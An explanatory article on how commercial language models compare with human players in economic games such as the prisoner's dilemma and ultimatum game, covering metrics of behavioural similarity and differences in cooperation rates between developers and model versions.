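# Why commercial language models differ in how closely they match human strategic behaviour

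## What does it mean for a language model to play like a person?

Large language models are computer programs that produce text by predicting what comes next, piece by piece. Since about 2022, researchers have been having them play the games that economists use to study how people cooperate, share and bargain, and comparing the models' choices with people's recorded choices. Commercial models, sold by companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, play very differently from one another.

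The prisoner's dilemma is the best-known of these games. Two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or to defect. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, had 25 models play it for ten rounds at these stakes:

| | The other player cooperates | The other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | You get 3, they get 3 | You get 0, they get 5 |
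| You defect | You get 5, they get 0 | You get 1, they get 1 |

The prompt used neutral letters in place of "cooperate" and "defect" and stated the number of rounds. In the first round, with no history to react to, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated every time, while GPT-5 Nano, a small OpenAI model, cooperated 2.4% of the time. These were the highest and lowest rates among the models. (Both figures pool the dilemma with nine related games, such as variants with other payoffs.) Both models are closed, meaning customers can use them only through their developers' products or programming interfaces (APIs), and the developers do not publish the trained parameters, or weights. Anyone can download and examine the weights of an open-weight model.

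### The dilemma and the selfish answer to it

Defecting earns 5 instead of 3 if the other player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other player defects. A player who cares only about their own points therefore defects whatever they expect the other to do, and two such players get 1 each when they could have had 3. Mutual defection is the game's Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because either player could gain 2 by defecting.

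Game theorists use backward induction to argue that selfish players will defect in every round of a ten-round game, even though each can answer a defection in the next round. No round follows the tenth, so selfish players defect in it. Both know this in round nine, when nothing they do can alter round ten, so they defect there as well. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first. The argument holds only if both players know which round is last and each is sure that the other reasons the same way. David Kreps and colleagues showed in 1982 that a little doubt about how the other player reasons can make it worthwhile even for a selfish player to cooperate early and defect late.

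People cooperate more than pure self-interest predicts. In one-shot dilemmas between strangers, the average cooperation rate is about 37%. This figure comes from *Risk and Temptation* (Mengel, 2018), a meta-study of 96 studies with more than 3,500 participants. *Instability of Defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma Under Best Experienced Payoff Dynamics* (2020) reports that the one-shot average is based on only part of that data, 29 laboratory sessions from 16 papers.

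The average also depends on the stakes. Mengel separates risk (what a player loses by cooperating with a defector) from temptation (what a player gains by defecting on a cooperator), and finds that risk best explains the variation across one-shot games. Dividing each by the gain from mutual cooperation over mutual defection gives the table above a temptation of (5 − 3)/(3 − 1) = 1 and a risk of (1 − 0)/(3 − 1) = 0.5. The median for both in the 29 sessions was 1. One-shot cooperation falls as risk rises, so people playing once at these stakes would probably cooperate somewhat more than 37% of the time.

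Repeated play also affects how often people cooperate. In the experiment behind *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), people cooperated in 56.1% of decisions when they kept the same partner and in 28.5% when the partners changed. According to the human studies that Affonso cites, cooperation typically falls to 10 to 20% in the last round when people know it is the last.

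The public goods game extends the dilemma to a group. Each of four players holds 10 tokens and decides how many to put into a common pot. In a typical version, every token in the pot pays half a token to each player, so contributing a token returns 0.5 to the contributor and 2 to the group. Selfish players contribute nothing and keep their 10. If everyone contributed everything, each would finish with 20. In the meta-analysis that Affonso uses as the human baseline, people contribute 37.7% of their tokens on average. Researchers often summarise play in games like these as a cooperation rate, the share of decisions in which a player takes the action that helps the group but lowers their own payoff.

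### Dividing money

In the dictator game, one player divides 100 tokens with another, who has no say. A selfish player keeps them all. People usually give away 20 to 30.

The ultimatum game adds a veto. The proposer suggests a split, and if the responder rejects it, neither gets anything. Backward induction predicts that a selfish responder accepts any positive amount, and that a selfish proposer therefore offers a single token. Human proposers offer about 40% on average. They have good reason to, because human responders often reject offers below roughly 30%.

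Teo (2026), in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, explains that behavioural economists represent such refusals by adding a fairness term to the money payoff. In a simple version, a responder who receives an offer of *s* tokens values it at *s* − α(50 − *s*), where α measures how much the responder dislikes getting less than an even split. If α is 1.5, an offer of 30 is worth zero to the responder, who refuses anything lower. A proposer who expects this may offer 40 out of caution, without being generous. In the dictator game, the responder cannot refuse, and human offers drop from about 40% to between 20 and 30%. The size of the drop roughly indicates how much of the human offer is caution. A model that gives half in both games shows no sign of that caution.

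The trust game also has two steps. An investor holds 10 tokens and sends any number of them to a second player. The experimenter triples the amount sent, and the second player then returns as much or as little as they like. A selfish second player returns nothing, so a selfish investor sends nothing and neither gains from the tripling. Human investors send about half of what they have, and second players return about 37% of the tripled sum. On those averages, an investor who sends 5 tokens gets back a little over 5.5 of the resulting 15.

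### Guessing what others will guess

The beauty contest tests reasoning about other people more than kindness to them. Each player in a group picks a whole number from 0 to 100, and the player closest to two-thirds of the group's average wins. The average cannot exceed 100, so a guess above 67 makes no sense. Once everyone realizes that, a guess above 44 makes no sense either, then one above 30, and so on down to 0, the Nash equilibrium. People's first guesses average about 37.

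Economists describe the gap with level-k reasoning, which ranks players by how many steps they take in reasoning about what others will do. Level-0 players pick without reflection and average 50. A level-1 player expects everyone else to be level-0 and picks two-thirds of 50, or about 33. A level-2 player expects level-1 opponents and picks about 22. A level-k player picks 50 × (2/3)^k, and solving for k converts a guess into a level. A guess of 37 gives a level of about 0.74, but if 37 is a group's average, the group may include people who take no steps, one step or several.

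Against a large group that averages 37, the best number is about 25, so a player who writes down the equilibrium answer of 0 will probably lose. This is one of several games in which a model can give the textbook answer and do badly against people. The one-token offer in the ultimatum game would also fail.

### How a company makes a commercial model

A model's choices in these games depend on several stages of training, and on the text that comes with the question.

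In pretraining, the developer adjusts the model's parameters until it predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) well across a very large body of text. Teo points out that the standard training material includes game theory textbooks, exam answers and online walkthroughs of Nash equilibria. It also includes a great deal of ordinary writing about how people treat each other. The result is a base model, which continues a text but does not reliably act as an assistant.

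Alignment tuning turns a base model into an assistant. The developer first trains the base model on example answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and then optimises it on preferences or rewards. The best-known method for the second step is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare answers, a separate model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the developer trains the assistant towards answers that this separate model scores highly. Anthropic also uses a written statement of values, which it calls a constitution. This training need not include any economic games, but it rewards some ways of treating other people over others.

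Many recent models also go through reasoning training, in which the developer rewards the model for reaching correct answers, often in mathematics or programming, after working through the problem at length. When a reasoning model plays a game, it may work out the equilibrium before it chooses.

The last influence is the system prompt, text that the company or a business customer places before the user's message to set out how the model should behave. It can change the model's choices without changing its parameters, as training does. Affonso accessed the models through APIs with no system prompt, so those results may not match how the same models behave in the companies' own chat products.

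Companies disclose the outline of this process but few details. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 items of information that a company might publish. About half, including Anthropic and OpenAI, disclosed the stages of training and the objective of each. But OpenAI and xAI each earned at most 3 of the 34 points for data, computing power, methods and other resources, and eight developers gave no information on the size, languages or subject matter of their training data. One item covers the system prompt, and a company can satisfy it by publishing the default text for just one of its channels.

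New laws have so far only modestly increased what companies disclose about training data. California has required summaries of training data since January 2026, and the European Union's AI Act requires them too. Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, judges the early summaries broad and vague. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* lists publicly available data, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. Such categories don't show how many worked solutions of the prisoner's dilemma a model's training data included, or what kind of answer its trainers preferred.

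According to OpenAI's European filing, *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), that model is not a fine-tune of an earlier one. If it plays like its predecessors, the reason would have to be shared data or shared methods.

The most serious gap in the evidence about causes is that developers of closed models do not publish their base models. Comparing a base model with its tuned version is the direct way to see what alignment tuning did. Researchers can do this with open-weight models when the developer releases both versions, so much of the causal evidence concerns open-weight models and may not carry over to closed ones. Even when both versions are available, developers usually do not disclose all the training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with its full data recipe.

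### Two senses of "alignment"

According to Anthropic's *Transparency Hub*, the later training of Claude Sonnet 5.5, released in September 2026, aimed to produce an assistant "whose behavior aligns with the values described in Claude's constitution". Alignment here means safe conduct, in which the model behaves in ways that its developer, or people more widely, would approve of.

Behavioural alignment is how closely a model's choices match the recorded choices of people. It is a descriptive standard, and it can conflict with safe conduct, a normative standard based on what people approve of. People defect on strangers about 63% of the time, keep most of the money in the dictator game and give up money to punish a stingy offer. A model with perfect behavioural alignment would do all of this in the same proportions. A model that always cooperated and always split evenly might please its developer,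 but it would match human behaviour poorly.

Neither Claude Opus 4.6 nor GPT-5 Nano matches people closely in this sense. GPT-5 Nano's first-round rate is about 35 percentage points away from the 37% for strangers who meet once, and Claude's is 63 points away. Claude is closer than GPT-5 Nano to the 56.1% for people with a fixed partner, so the models' ranking depends on the choice of human baseline.

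Researchers need to know how human-like a model is because some now use models in place of human subjects, who cost more and take longer to recruit. Teo argues that the substitution fails in strategic games. Results from surveys and other experiments are more mixed. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), Peng and colleagues simulated individual people using more than 500 survey answers from each. Among other distortions, the simulations answered more knowledgeably and rationally than the people did. Richer material seems to help with some distortions. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), simulations built from people's own accounts of themselves agreed more with those people than with the model's default answers.

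Firms have a different interest, since some now let models buy and negotiate for them. A firm may not want an agent that behaves like a person, with a person's grudges and miscalculations, but it does need to predict what the agent will do. If the agent is negotiating with a human, it also needs to make offers that the human will accept.

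## How is closeness to human behaviour measured?

Researchers compare a model with people by collecting choices from both and reducing the difference to a number. They use several methods, and the ranking of the models can depend on the method.

### Averages and distributions

The simplest measure is the gap between the average human choice and the model's average choice. It is often the only one available, because a figure from a meta-analysis comes without the individual choices behind it. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, criticises earlier work for scoring models on averages rather than whole distributions. This criticism does not apply to a single choice between cooperating and defecting, because the cooperation rate fixes the whole distribution. But when players choose an amount of money, very different distributions can have the same average.

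A model can come close to the average human choice without matching the distribution of human choices. Suppose that human proposers in an ultimatum game offer 20%, 40% or 50% of the pot with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, for an average of 41%. Model A always offers 40%, so its average is 1 point away, but it never makes the 50% offer that people make half the time. Model B makes the three offers with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. Its average is 35%, which is 6 points away, but its distribution of offers is roughly similar to the human one.

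Jensen-Shannon divergence compares the full distributions. Write *h* for the share of human choices that fall on an option, *m* for the model's share, and *a* for the average of the two. Then, summing over all the options,

JSD = ½ Σ *h* log₂(*h*/*a*) + ½ Σ *m* log₂(*m*/*a*)

An option that one side never picks adds nothing to that side's sum. The result is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. For Model B, the averages are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, the two sums are about 0.044 and 0.042, and the divergence is about 0.04. For Model A, the averages are 0.1, 0.65 and 0.25, the sums are about 0.37 and 0.62, and the divergence is about 0.49. Model B is therefore far closer to the human distribution, even though Model A is closer to the human mean.

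The formula treats options as unordered labels. If every person offered 50% and a model always offered 49%, the divergence would be 1, the same as for a model that always offered nothing. *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) points out that total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the shares, has the same limitation.

Many researchers therefore prefer the Wasserstein distance for amounts of money. It is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where work is the probability moved times the distance it moves. Turning Model B into the human distribution requires moving 0.2 of the probability from 20% to 50%, so its distance is 0.2 × 30 = 6 points. Model A's distance is 0.2 × 20 + 0.5 × 10 = 9 points. Model B is still closer, but by much less than when measured by the divergences. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025), on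 experiments in operations management, also splits the distance into mismatches in mean and spread, which distinguishes a model with the wrong centre from one with too little variety.

A distance needs reference points before it means much. Model B's 0.04 looks tiny, but a guess that gave each of the three offers a probability of one third would score about 0.02, which is better. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, build this comparison into their score:

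score = 100 × (1 − model's distance from people / uniform guess's distance from people)

One score compares the total variation distance between model and human response distributions with the distance for a uniform guess, which is averaged over each dataset. A score of 100 is a perfect match, and 0 is no better than the uniform guess. Across 20 datasets of surveys, judgments and economic choices, the closed model Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored highest of 45 models, at 40.8. Ten models scored below zero.

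Even two samples of people differ a little. Huang, Xie and colleagues (2026) resampled their human data in *BehaviorBench* to measure this difference. For first-round choices in economic games, the Wasserstein distance between human samples was 2.0. The distance from the human data was 21.3 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the closest closed model, and 31.4 for GPT-5.4.

### A behavioural Turing test

Alan Turing proposed in 1950 that a judge question a person and a machine and try to tell which is which. Mei, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *A Turing test of whether AI chatbots are behaviorally similar to humans*, replaced the conversation with choices in economic games. They randomly drew one of the model's choices and one human choice, and repeated this 10,000 times. In each pair, the choice that was more common among people won, and equally common choices tied.

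The human choices came from MobLab, a platform for running economic experiments in class. The dataset covers 88,595 players, mostly college and high-school students, in 59 countries between 2015 and 2023. When Mei and colleagues compared two human choices, each won 39.5% of the time and the rest were ties. Against human choices, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 passed the test, winning 45.2% of the time and losing 31.3%. GPT-3.5 failed, winning 30.0% and losing 45.3%. Both models are closed and long out of date, but researchers still use the test and the dataset.

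A model can look more human than a person does. *Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation* (2026) explains that a player who always makes the most common human choice can never lose a comparison with a person, whereas real people sometimes make unusual choices and lose. In the ultimatum game, GPT-4 offered exactly half every time, which was the most common human offer, and it won 66.1% of the comparisons and tied the others. In the prisoner's dilemma, it cooperated in 91.7% of first rounds, while 54.9% of people defected, and it won only 3.8% of the comparisons.

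A third imaginary player makes the problem plain. Model C always offers 50%, the most common offer in the worked example.

| Proposer | Gap in means (points) | Jensen-Shannon divergence | Wasserstein distance (points) | Turing test: win / tie / loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A (always 40%) | 1 | 0.49 | 9 | 20% / 30% / 50% |
| Model B (20%, 40% or 50%) | 6 | 0.04 | 6 | 21% / 32% / 47% |
| Model C (always 50%) | 9 | 0.31 | 9 | 50% / 50% / 0% |
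| People | 0 | 0 | 0 | 31% / 38% / 31% |

Model A comes closest to human behaviour when measured by the mean, Model B by either distance, and Model C by the Turing test. The Turing test also barely separates Model A from Model B. Mei and colleagues acknowledge the test's weakness, noting that a judge who also knew the machine's habits would identify a player like Model C every time.

The Turing test and the Wasserstein distance also rank real models differently. *How Different AI Chatbots Behave?* (Xie, Liu and colleagues, 2024) applied both to 17 models. Among the five flagships, Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B did best on the Turing test, winning 46.4% of comparisons, but was only fourth by distance. A version of GPT-3.5 was the closest of all 17 by distance, probably because its choices were more varied. An earlier version of GPT-3.5 was the model that had failed the test of Mei and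 colleagues.

### Playing a game and predicting people

Asking a model to play a game shows how it behaves as a player, while asking it what people will do shows what it has learned about people. The results can differ completely. A model that gives half in the dictator game may still predict correctly that most people give less. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) states that a model at Nash equilibrium would predict real people poorly. Behavioural alignment concerns play, but much of the evidence about causes comes from prediction, so the difference matters when interpreting that evidence.

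Researchers get predictions from models in several ways. Hu and colleagues ask tuned models to state a percentage for each option. Shapira and colleagues show the model a real game up to a person's decision, then read the probabilities it gives words such as "accept" and "reject" as the next word. Huang and colleagues show a model one person's earlier moves and ask for the next one.

Predicting individuals well and reproducing a population are different skills, and may even conflict. In the worked example, someone who guessed 40% for every person's offer would be off by 9 points on average. Someone who drew each guess at random from the exact human distribution would be off by 11.4 points on average, even though those guesses would reproduce the population better.

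This may be part of what Huang and colleagues found across game and survey tasks. Of the 20 models they ranked, the closed Claude Opus 4.6 came third at predicting individuals and ninth at matching distributions. Centaur, an open-weight model its developers had fine-tuned on psychology experiments, came 18th at predicting individuals and second at matching distributions. Of the seven leading models they examined more closely, Claude Opus 5 had the smallest error in the population mean, but its answers had only 53% of the human spread (measured by standard deviation). None of the general-purpose models among the seven exceeded 70%, while Centaur reached 93%.

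Shapira and colleagues score a model by correlating its predicted probabilities with human decisions, coded as 1 for accepting or cooperating and 0 otherwise. The correlation measures whether the predictions are higher where people cooperate more, but not whether they are too high or too low overall. If people cooperate 60%, 40% and 20% of the time in three situations, and a model predicts 90%, 80% and 70%, the correlation between the two sets of rates is 1, even though the predictions are 40 percentage points too high on average.

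The size of a correlation also depends on whether the human data are individual decisions or choice rates. If a model predicts the three true rates exactly, and the situations are equally frequent, its correlation with the rates is 1. Its correlation with individual yes-or-no decisions is only 0.33, because a rate does not show which person will cooperate. Shapira and colleagues use individual decisions for repeated games, where every history is different, and choice rates for one-shot games, where many people face the same problem. Correlations can therefore be compared between models tested on the same data, but not between the two kinds of data.

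### Changed rules and fitted models

All the measures so far cover one version of a game at a time. Another approach is to change the rules or the stakes and check whether the model's choices change as people's do. For example, people give less in a dictator game than in an ultimatum game. In Mei and colleagues' sessions, GPT-4 gave exactly half in both, although it never lost a Turing-test comparison in the ultimatum game.

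*Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026) applies the idea more widely. Its method starts from effects that later, independent human studies have supported, rebuilds the tasks for model agents, and compares the effects one at a time. This avoids mistaking a lucky match in one game for similar behaviour. For example, Gao, Burtch and colleagues (2024) found in *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates* that some closed models gave the same answers after a change of rules that altered people's choices. But a model can also reproduce an effect while its choices stay far from people's, as when people go from 40 to 25 and the model goes from 80 to 65.

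In repeated games, closeness also depends on how behaviour changes over time. In the public goods experiment that Teo uses as a baseline, people's contributions fell from round to round, while those of the open-weight Qwen 2.5 models stayed flat or rose. An average over ten rounds could have hidden this difference.

Researchers can also fit one formula to both sides and compare the results. Mei and colleagues supposed that each player tries to maximise

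*b* × own payoff + (1 − *b*) × partner's payoff

A player with *b* = 1 is purely selfish, and one with *b* = 0.5 cares only about the total payoff. For each value of *b*, the shortfall is how far the player's choices fell below the best possible result against human partners. The estimated *b* is the value with the smallest average squared shortfall. This estimate was 0.5 for both chatbots and 0.6 for people.

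A single number like this is easy to compare, but it can hide large differences in behaviour. Xie and colleagues got 0.5 for all five of their flagship models, even though many runs of Gemini 1.5 Pro offered $90 or more out of $100 in the ultimatum game and most of the other models usually offered $50. This is partly because the formula treats every division of a fixed sum as equally good at *b* = 0.5, so in the dictator game it can't distinguish a player who keeps everything from one who gives everything away. Mei and colleagues therefore also tried a curved version, in which the split matters. The human value of 0.6 is a compromise among people who differ a lot, and it predicts their behaviour less well than 0.5 predicts GPT-4's.

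Using theories about people to describe machines is also risky. In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026) instead used an automated search to write short programs that predict each player's next move in rock-paper-scissors. They caution that a program may predict choices well without being the mechanism that produces them.

### A thousand answers from one model

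Gao and colleagues ran each of eight models 1,000 times and compared the answers with those of 108 people. Each model's 1,000 answers come from the same parameters and prompt, so they resemble the answers of one person asked 1,000 times, with their memory wiped after each answer, more than those of 1,000 different people.

More runs give a more precise estimate of how often a model makes a given choice. If a model picks an option half the time, 1,000 runs estimate that rate to within about 3 percentage points, compared with about 9 for a sample of 108 people. But the narrow margin applies only to that version of the model, with that prompt and those settings, and more runs of the same prompt can't show how the model would respond to a different one. Gao and colleagues found that translating the prompt, or telling the model to be a "rational" player, could shift the distribution of choices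 markedly even when the rules stayed the same.

*From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) accepts that repeated runs may be independent draws from a model's distribution, but treating them as independent participants is an error that inflates the sample size and makes confidence intervals too narrow. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends counting distinct prompts, or groups of runs, instead of single answers. Claims about companies have an even smaller sample size. Affonso's 25 models give at most 25 units, however many games each one played, and perhaps fewer because models from one company probably share data and methods.

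Repeated runs of a model also fail to reproduce the differences between people. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) reports on 14,000 simulated survey respondents, each given the attributes of a real one. Rerunning the model added only 12% of the variation that remains among people after accounting for those attributes. In another survey comparison, *Synthetic social data* (2025), the average of two randomly chosen people was closer to the true population mean than the models' average in 60.8% of cases. A single person was closer in 47.5%. These results concern opinions, and results for games might differ, but they suggest that even a large number of model answers can provide little information about people.

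Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random, widens the spread of its responses. Teo found that settings like this reproduced some of the variety in human behaviour in open-weight models, but not the mixture of reasoning that produces it in people.

Whether a narrow spread counts against a model depends on how the model is used. Mei and colleagues point out that one person playing the dictator game 30 times might also give much the same amount each time. A narrow spread can therefore be realistic for a model that negotiates as a single agent, but not for one that stands in for a thousand different subjects.

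### Which people?

All of these measures need a human baseline, and no baseline is neutral. In MobLab's five-round prisoner's dilemma, 45.1% of players cooperated in the first round. GPT-5 Nano's first-round play is closer than Claude Opus 4.6's to that figure and to Mengel's one-shot average, but Claude Opus 4.6's is closer to the figure for people with a fixed partner. The players, the payoffs and the number of rounds all differ between these sources, so it is hard to say which difference matters most.

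How human a model appears can depend on which human sample it is compared with. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) scored how consistently models allocated money across risky options, on a scale from 0 to 1. The open-weight Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.953, which is within the range of averages from comparable human experiments (0.881 to 0.980). But it was significantly less consistent than the one human sample the study used as its reference.

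Shapira and colleagues found that either a base model or its tuned version can predict people better, depending on whether the game is one-shot or repeated. Their human players faced language models, in most of the games without knowing it, so the baseline reflects how people respond to a machine's moves rather than to each other's.

Student data have limits, as Mei and colleagues acknowledge, and people recruited online differ from students in their habits. Hu and colleagues handle this by describing the population in the prompt, for instance as American workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. This suits studies that predict how a particular population will behave, but when a model plays as itself, the researcher has to choose which population to compare it with. The researcher must also decide which records to keep. Huang and colleagues, who also use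 MobLab, discarded a third of the raw records because of invalid moves, gaps or non-standard versions of the games.

Testing people and models under matched conditions removes some of the doubt about comparing them. Wang and colleagues took an existing study in which 411 people played 300 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against simple programs, and had language models play the same programs for the same points, with prompts based on the instructions given to the people. Few comparisons of commercial models are matched this closely. More often, the human figure comes from a different game played in a different decade, and only the people played for real money.

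## How much do commercial models differ in cooperation?

Affonso compared 25 models from seven developers on 38 games, in 51,906 trials. A trial is one complete play of a game, usually lasting ten rounds. Eight of the models came from OpenAI, six each from Anthropic and Google, two from DeepSeek, and one each from Meta, Mistral and Alibaba.

Every prompt contained the rules in ordinary sentences, a record of both players' moves and earnings so far, and a request for the next move. The software labelled the options with a new pair of neutral letters for each trial, such as J and F, and shuffled the options each round, so that a bias towards one letter or the first option would not be mistaken for cooperation.

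Sixteen models, mostly the developers' cheaper ones, played one another, copies of themselves and a set of fixed programs, with five trials for each combination of game and opponent. Nine larger models, which Affonso calls frontier models, played only the fixed programs, with one trial each. No model played against a person. The prisoner's dilemma had 13 fixed programs. Tit-for-tat, for example, cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. Grim trigger cooperates until the other player defects, then always defects.

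### Rates by company

| Company | Cooperation rate over all rounds (%) |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6: 71.5; Sonnet 4.6: 70.9; Opus 4.5: 70.4; Sonnet 4.5: 69.0; Haiku 4.5: 39.8; Haiku 4.5 with thinking: 39.3 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1: 53.7; GPT-4o Mini: 50.3; GPT-5.4: 48.4; GPT-4.1 Mini: 38.5; GPT-5.3: 23.0; GPT-4.1 Nano: 15.1; GPT-5 Mini: 6.3; GPT-5 Nano: 1.5 |
| Google | Gemini 3 Flash: 56.8; Gemini 3 Pro: 56.2; Gemini 3.1 Pro: 35.7; Gemini 2.5 Flash: 28.5; 2.5 Flash with thinking: 26.5; Gemini 2.0 Flash: 8.3 |
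| Others (mostly open-weight) | Qwen 3.5 Flash: 49.4; Ministral 14B: 37.5; DeepSeek R1: 36.6; DeepSeek V3: 31.0; Llama 3.3 70B: 19.9 |

Affonso labels these as prisoner's dilemma rates in one figure, but they pool ten games. Four are versions of the dilemma and three are public goods games. The others involve a shared resource that collapses if players take too much, a restaurant bill that diners split equally, and a bar that is worth visiting only if fewer than 60% of the players go. It is not obvious which choice in the bar game counts as cooperation. The rate is also hard to interpret in the harshest version of the dilemma, where a lone defector earns 7 and the partner nothing. Two players who take turns defecting would average 3.5 a round, more than the 3 each would get from steady cooperation, but their cooperation rate would be only 50%.

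People cooperate 37% of the time on average in one-shot dilemmas and 37.7% in public goods games. Both averages fall near the middle of the models' range, but the models played repeated games. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* reports 56.1% for people with a fixed partner in a repeated game, though that game lasted 100 rounds. Among closed models, Gemini 3.1 Pro is closest to 37%, and its predecessor, Gemini 3 Pro, is closest to 56.1%. None of these human figures comes from the same mixture of games that the models played.

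The models were much more alike in other kinds of game. In coordination games, where both players usually gain by making matching choices, their scores ran from 0.62 to 0.85. Scores for strategic depth, from games such as the beauty contest, ran from 0.54 to 0.90. Affonso gives the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean, as 0.06 for coordination and 0.11 for depth. For cooperation, the headline figure is instead that Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 48 times as often as GPT-5 Nano. That ratio is not comparable with a coefficient of variation, but the coefficient for the 25 cooperation rates in the table is about 0.52, still much higher than for coordination or depth.

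The ratio of 48 is so large mainly because one small model, GPT-5 Nano, has a near-zero rate. Without it, the lowest rate is GPT-5 Mini's 6.3%, and the ratio drops to 11. The gap in percentage points only falls from 70 to 65, so it is a better summary of how far apart the models are.

### Does the company predict cooperation better than size does?

Affonso says that the company behind a model explains more of the variation in cooperation than the model's size, reasoning ability or generation, and cites a supplementary table as evidence. The table lists each company's average and range, but has no data on size and no measure of explained variation. Affonso acknowledges in the supplementary notes that there are too few models per company for formal tests. Some of the averages are also hard to reconcile with the rates for individual models. For example, Anthropic's six rates average about 60%,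 but the table gives 55.2%.

In a rough check using the 25 published rates, grouping the models by company accounts for about 40% of the variation between them, while seven random groups of the same sizes would account for 25% on average. Splitting the models into the nine frontier models and the 16 others accounts for 36%, compared with about 4% for two random groups.

The company that made a model still seems to matter. Among the 20 models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, company accounts for 36% of the variation, compared with 11% for random groups. But we can't tell from these data whether company matters more than size, because the frontier models faced different opponents from the rest. Affonso attributes the differences between companies to their methods of alignment tuning, but this is an interpretation.

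Models from the same company can also differ completely in how often they cooperate. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) had twelve open-weight models, all small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card, play a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with the standard payoffs. Each model played against copies of itself. Alibaba's Qwen3-4B never cooperated, while its Qwen3-8B, from the same generation, always did.

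### Changes between versions

Affonso reports that cooperation fell from 50.3% to 1.5% across generations of OpenAI's models and rose from 8.3% to 56.8% across generations of Google's. Both series leave out models that do not fit the trend.

The OpenAI series starts with GPT-4o Mini and ends with GPT-5 Nano, the smallest model of each generation. GPT-4o had no Nano version, so both generation and size change across the series. Cooperation still fell within each small size, from 50.3% to 38.5% to 6.3% across the Mini models and from 15.1% to 1.5% across the Nano models. Among the larger models, it fell from 53.7% for GPT-4.1 to 23.0% for GPT-5.3, then rose to 48.4% for GPT-5.4. With one trial per opponent, the 95% confidence interval for GPT-5.4 runs from 39.8% to 57.0%, so it may be as cooperative as GPT-4.1 or somewhat less. It is clearly more cooperative than GPT-5.3, whose interval ends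 at 29.0%.

Cooperation rose across Google's successive Flash models, from 8.3% to 28.5% to 56.8%. But Gemini 3.1 Pro, the newest Google model in the data, cooperated 35.7% of the time, 20 percentage points less than Gemini 3 Pro.

These changes matter to a firm that replaces one version with the next, but Affonso overstates one of them. Affonso warns that a firm moving from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini would get a model that defects 33 times as often. By the published rates, defection less than doubles, from about 50% to 94%, while cooperation falls to an eighth of its former level.

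### The last round

In the last round, when nobody can punish a defection, Affonso found large differences even between models with similar averages.

| Model | Round 1 | Round 5 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 79.2% | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 73.6% | 60.9% | 32.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9% | 65.6% | 54.1% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.5% | 41.1% | 30.4% | 0% |
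| GPT-4.1 | 89.7% | 57.4% | 47.1% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.4% | 1.9% | 1.3% | 0.5% |

Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 41 of 72 last rounds and Gemini 3 Pro in none of 61, a difference too large to attribute to the small number of trials. Cooperation does not divide exactly by company, since GPT-4.1 behaved almost like the Gemini models, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 cooperated much less in last rounds than the other three frontier Claude models, whose rates were all between 56% and 59%.

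Affonso suggests that Claude Opus treats cooperation as valuable in itself, and notes that its written reasoning refers to fairness even in the last round. But Affonso admits that the model may simply not apply backward induction to the decision. Its cooperation rate was nearly the same in rounds nine and ten, as one would expect of a model that keeps repaying cooperation with cooperation and never adjusts for the end of the game.

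Affonso cites last-round cooperation of 10 to 20% for people, which would put Claude Opus far above them and Gemini 3 Pro somewhat below. But those people were playing other people, who may also have been defecting by then. Claude Opus faced fixed programs that were more cooperative. In 72% of its decisions, the program had cooperated in the previous round.

De Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026) made a closer comparison with humans in *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*. They gave closed models the instructions from an earlier experiment with people. In each of 20 rounds, players chose between two investment projects. If both players cooperated, each earned 5, and if both defected, each earned 3. If only one defected, the defector earned 7 and the other earned 2. Every partner followed a script, although the players believed the partner was a person or were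 led to expect one. Partners with a generous script always cooperated after the player cooperated, and sometimes after the player defected. Partners with an extortionate script cooperated only enough to keep the player cooperating. The researchers also varied the partner's reputation and the emotions on the partner's computer-drawn face.

With generous partners, people cooperated in 171 of 329 last rounds, or 52%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 always cooperated and GPT-5.2 never did, so neither model behaved like people. If about half of people cooperate with a generous partner in the last round, then the 57% in Affonso's data, against a mostly cooperative set of programs, may be closer to human behaviour than the 10 to 20% suggests.

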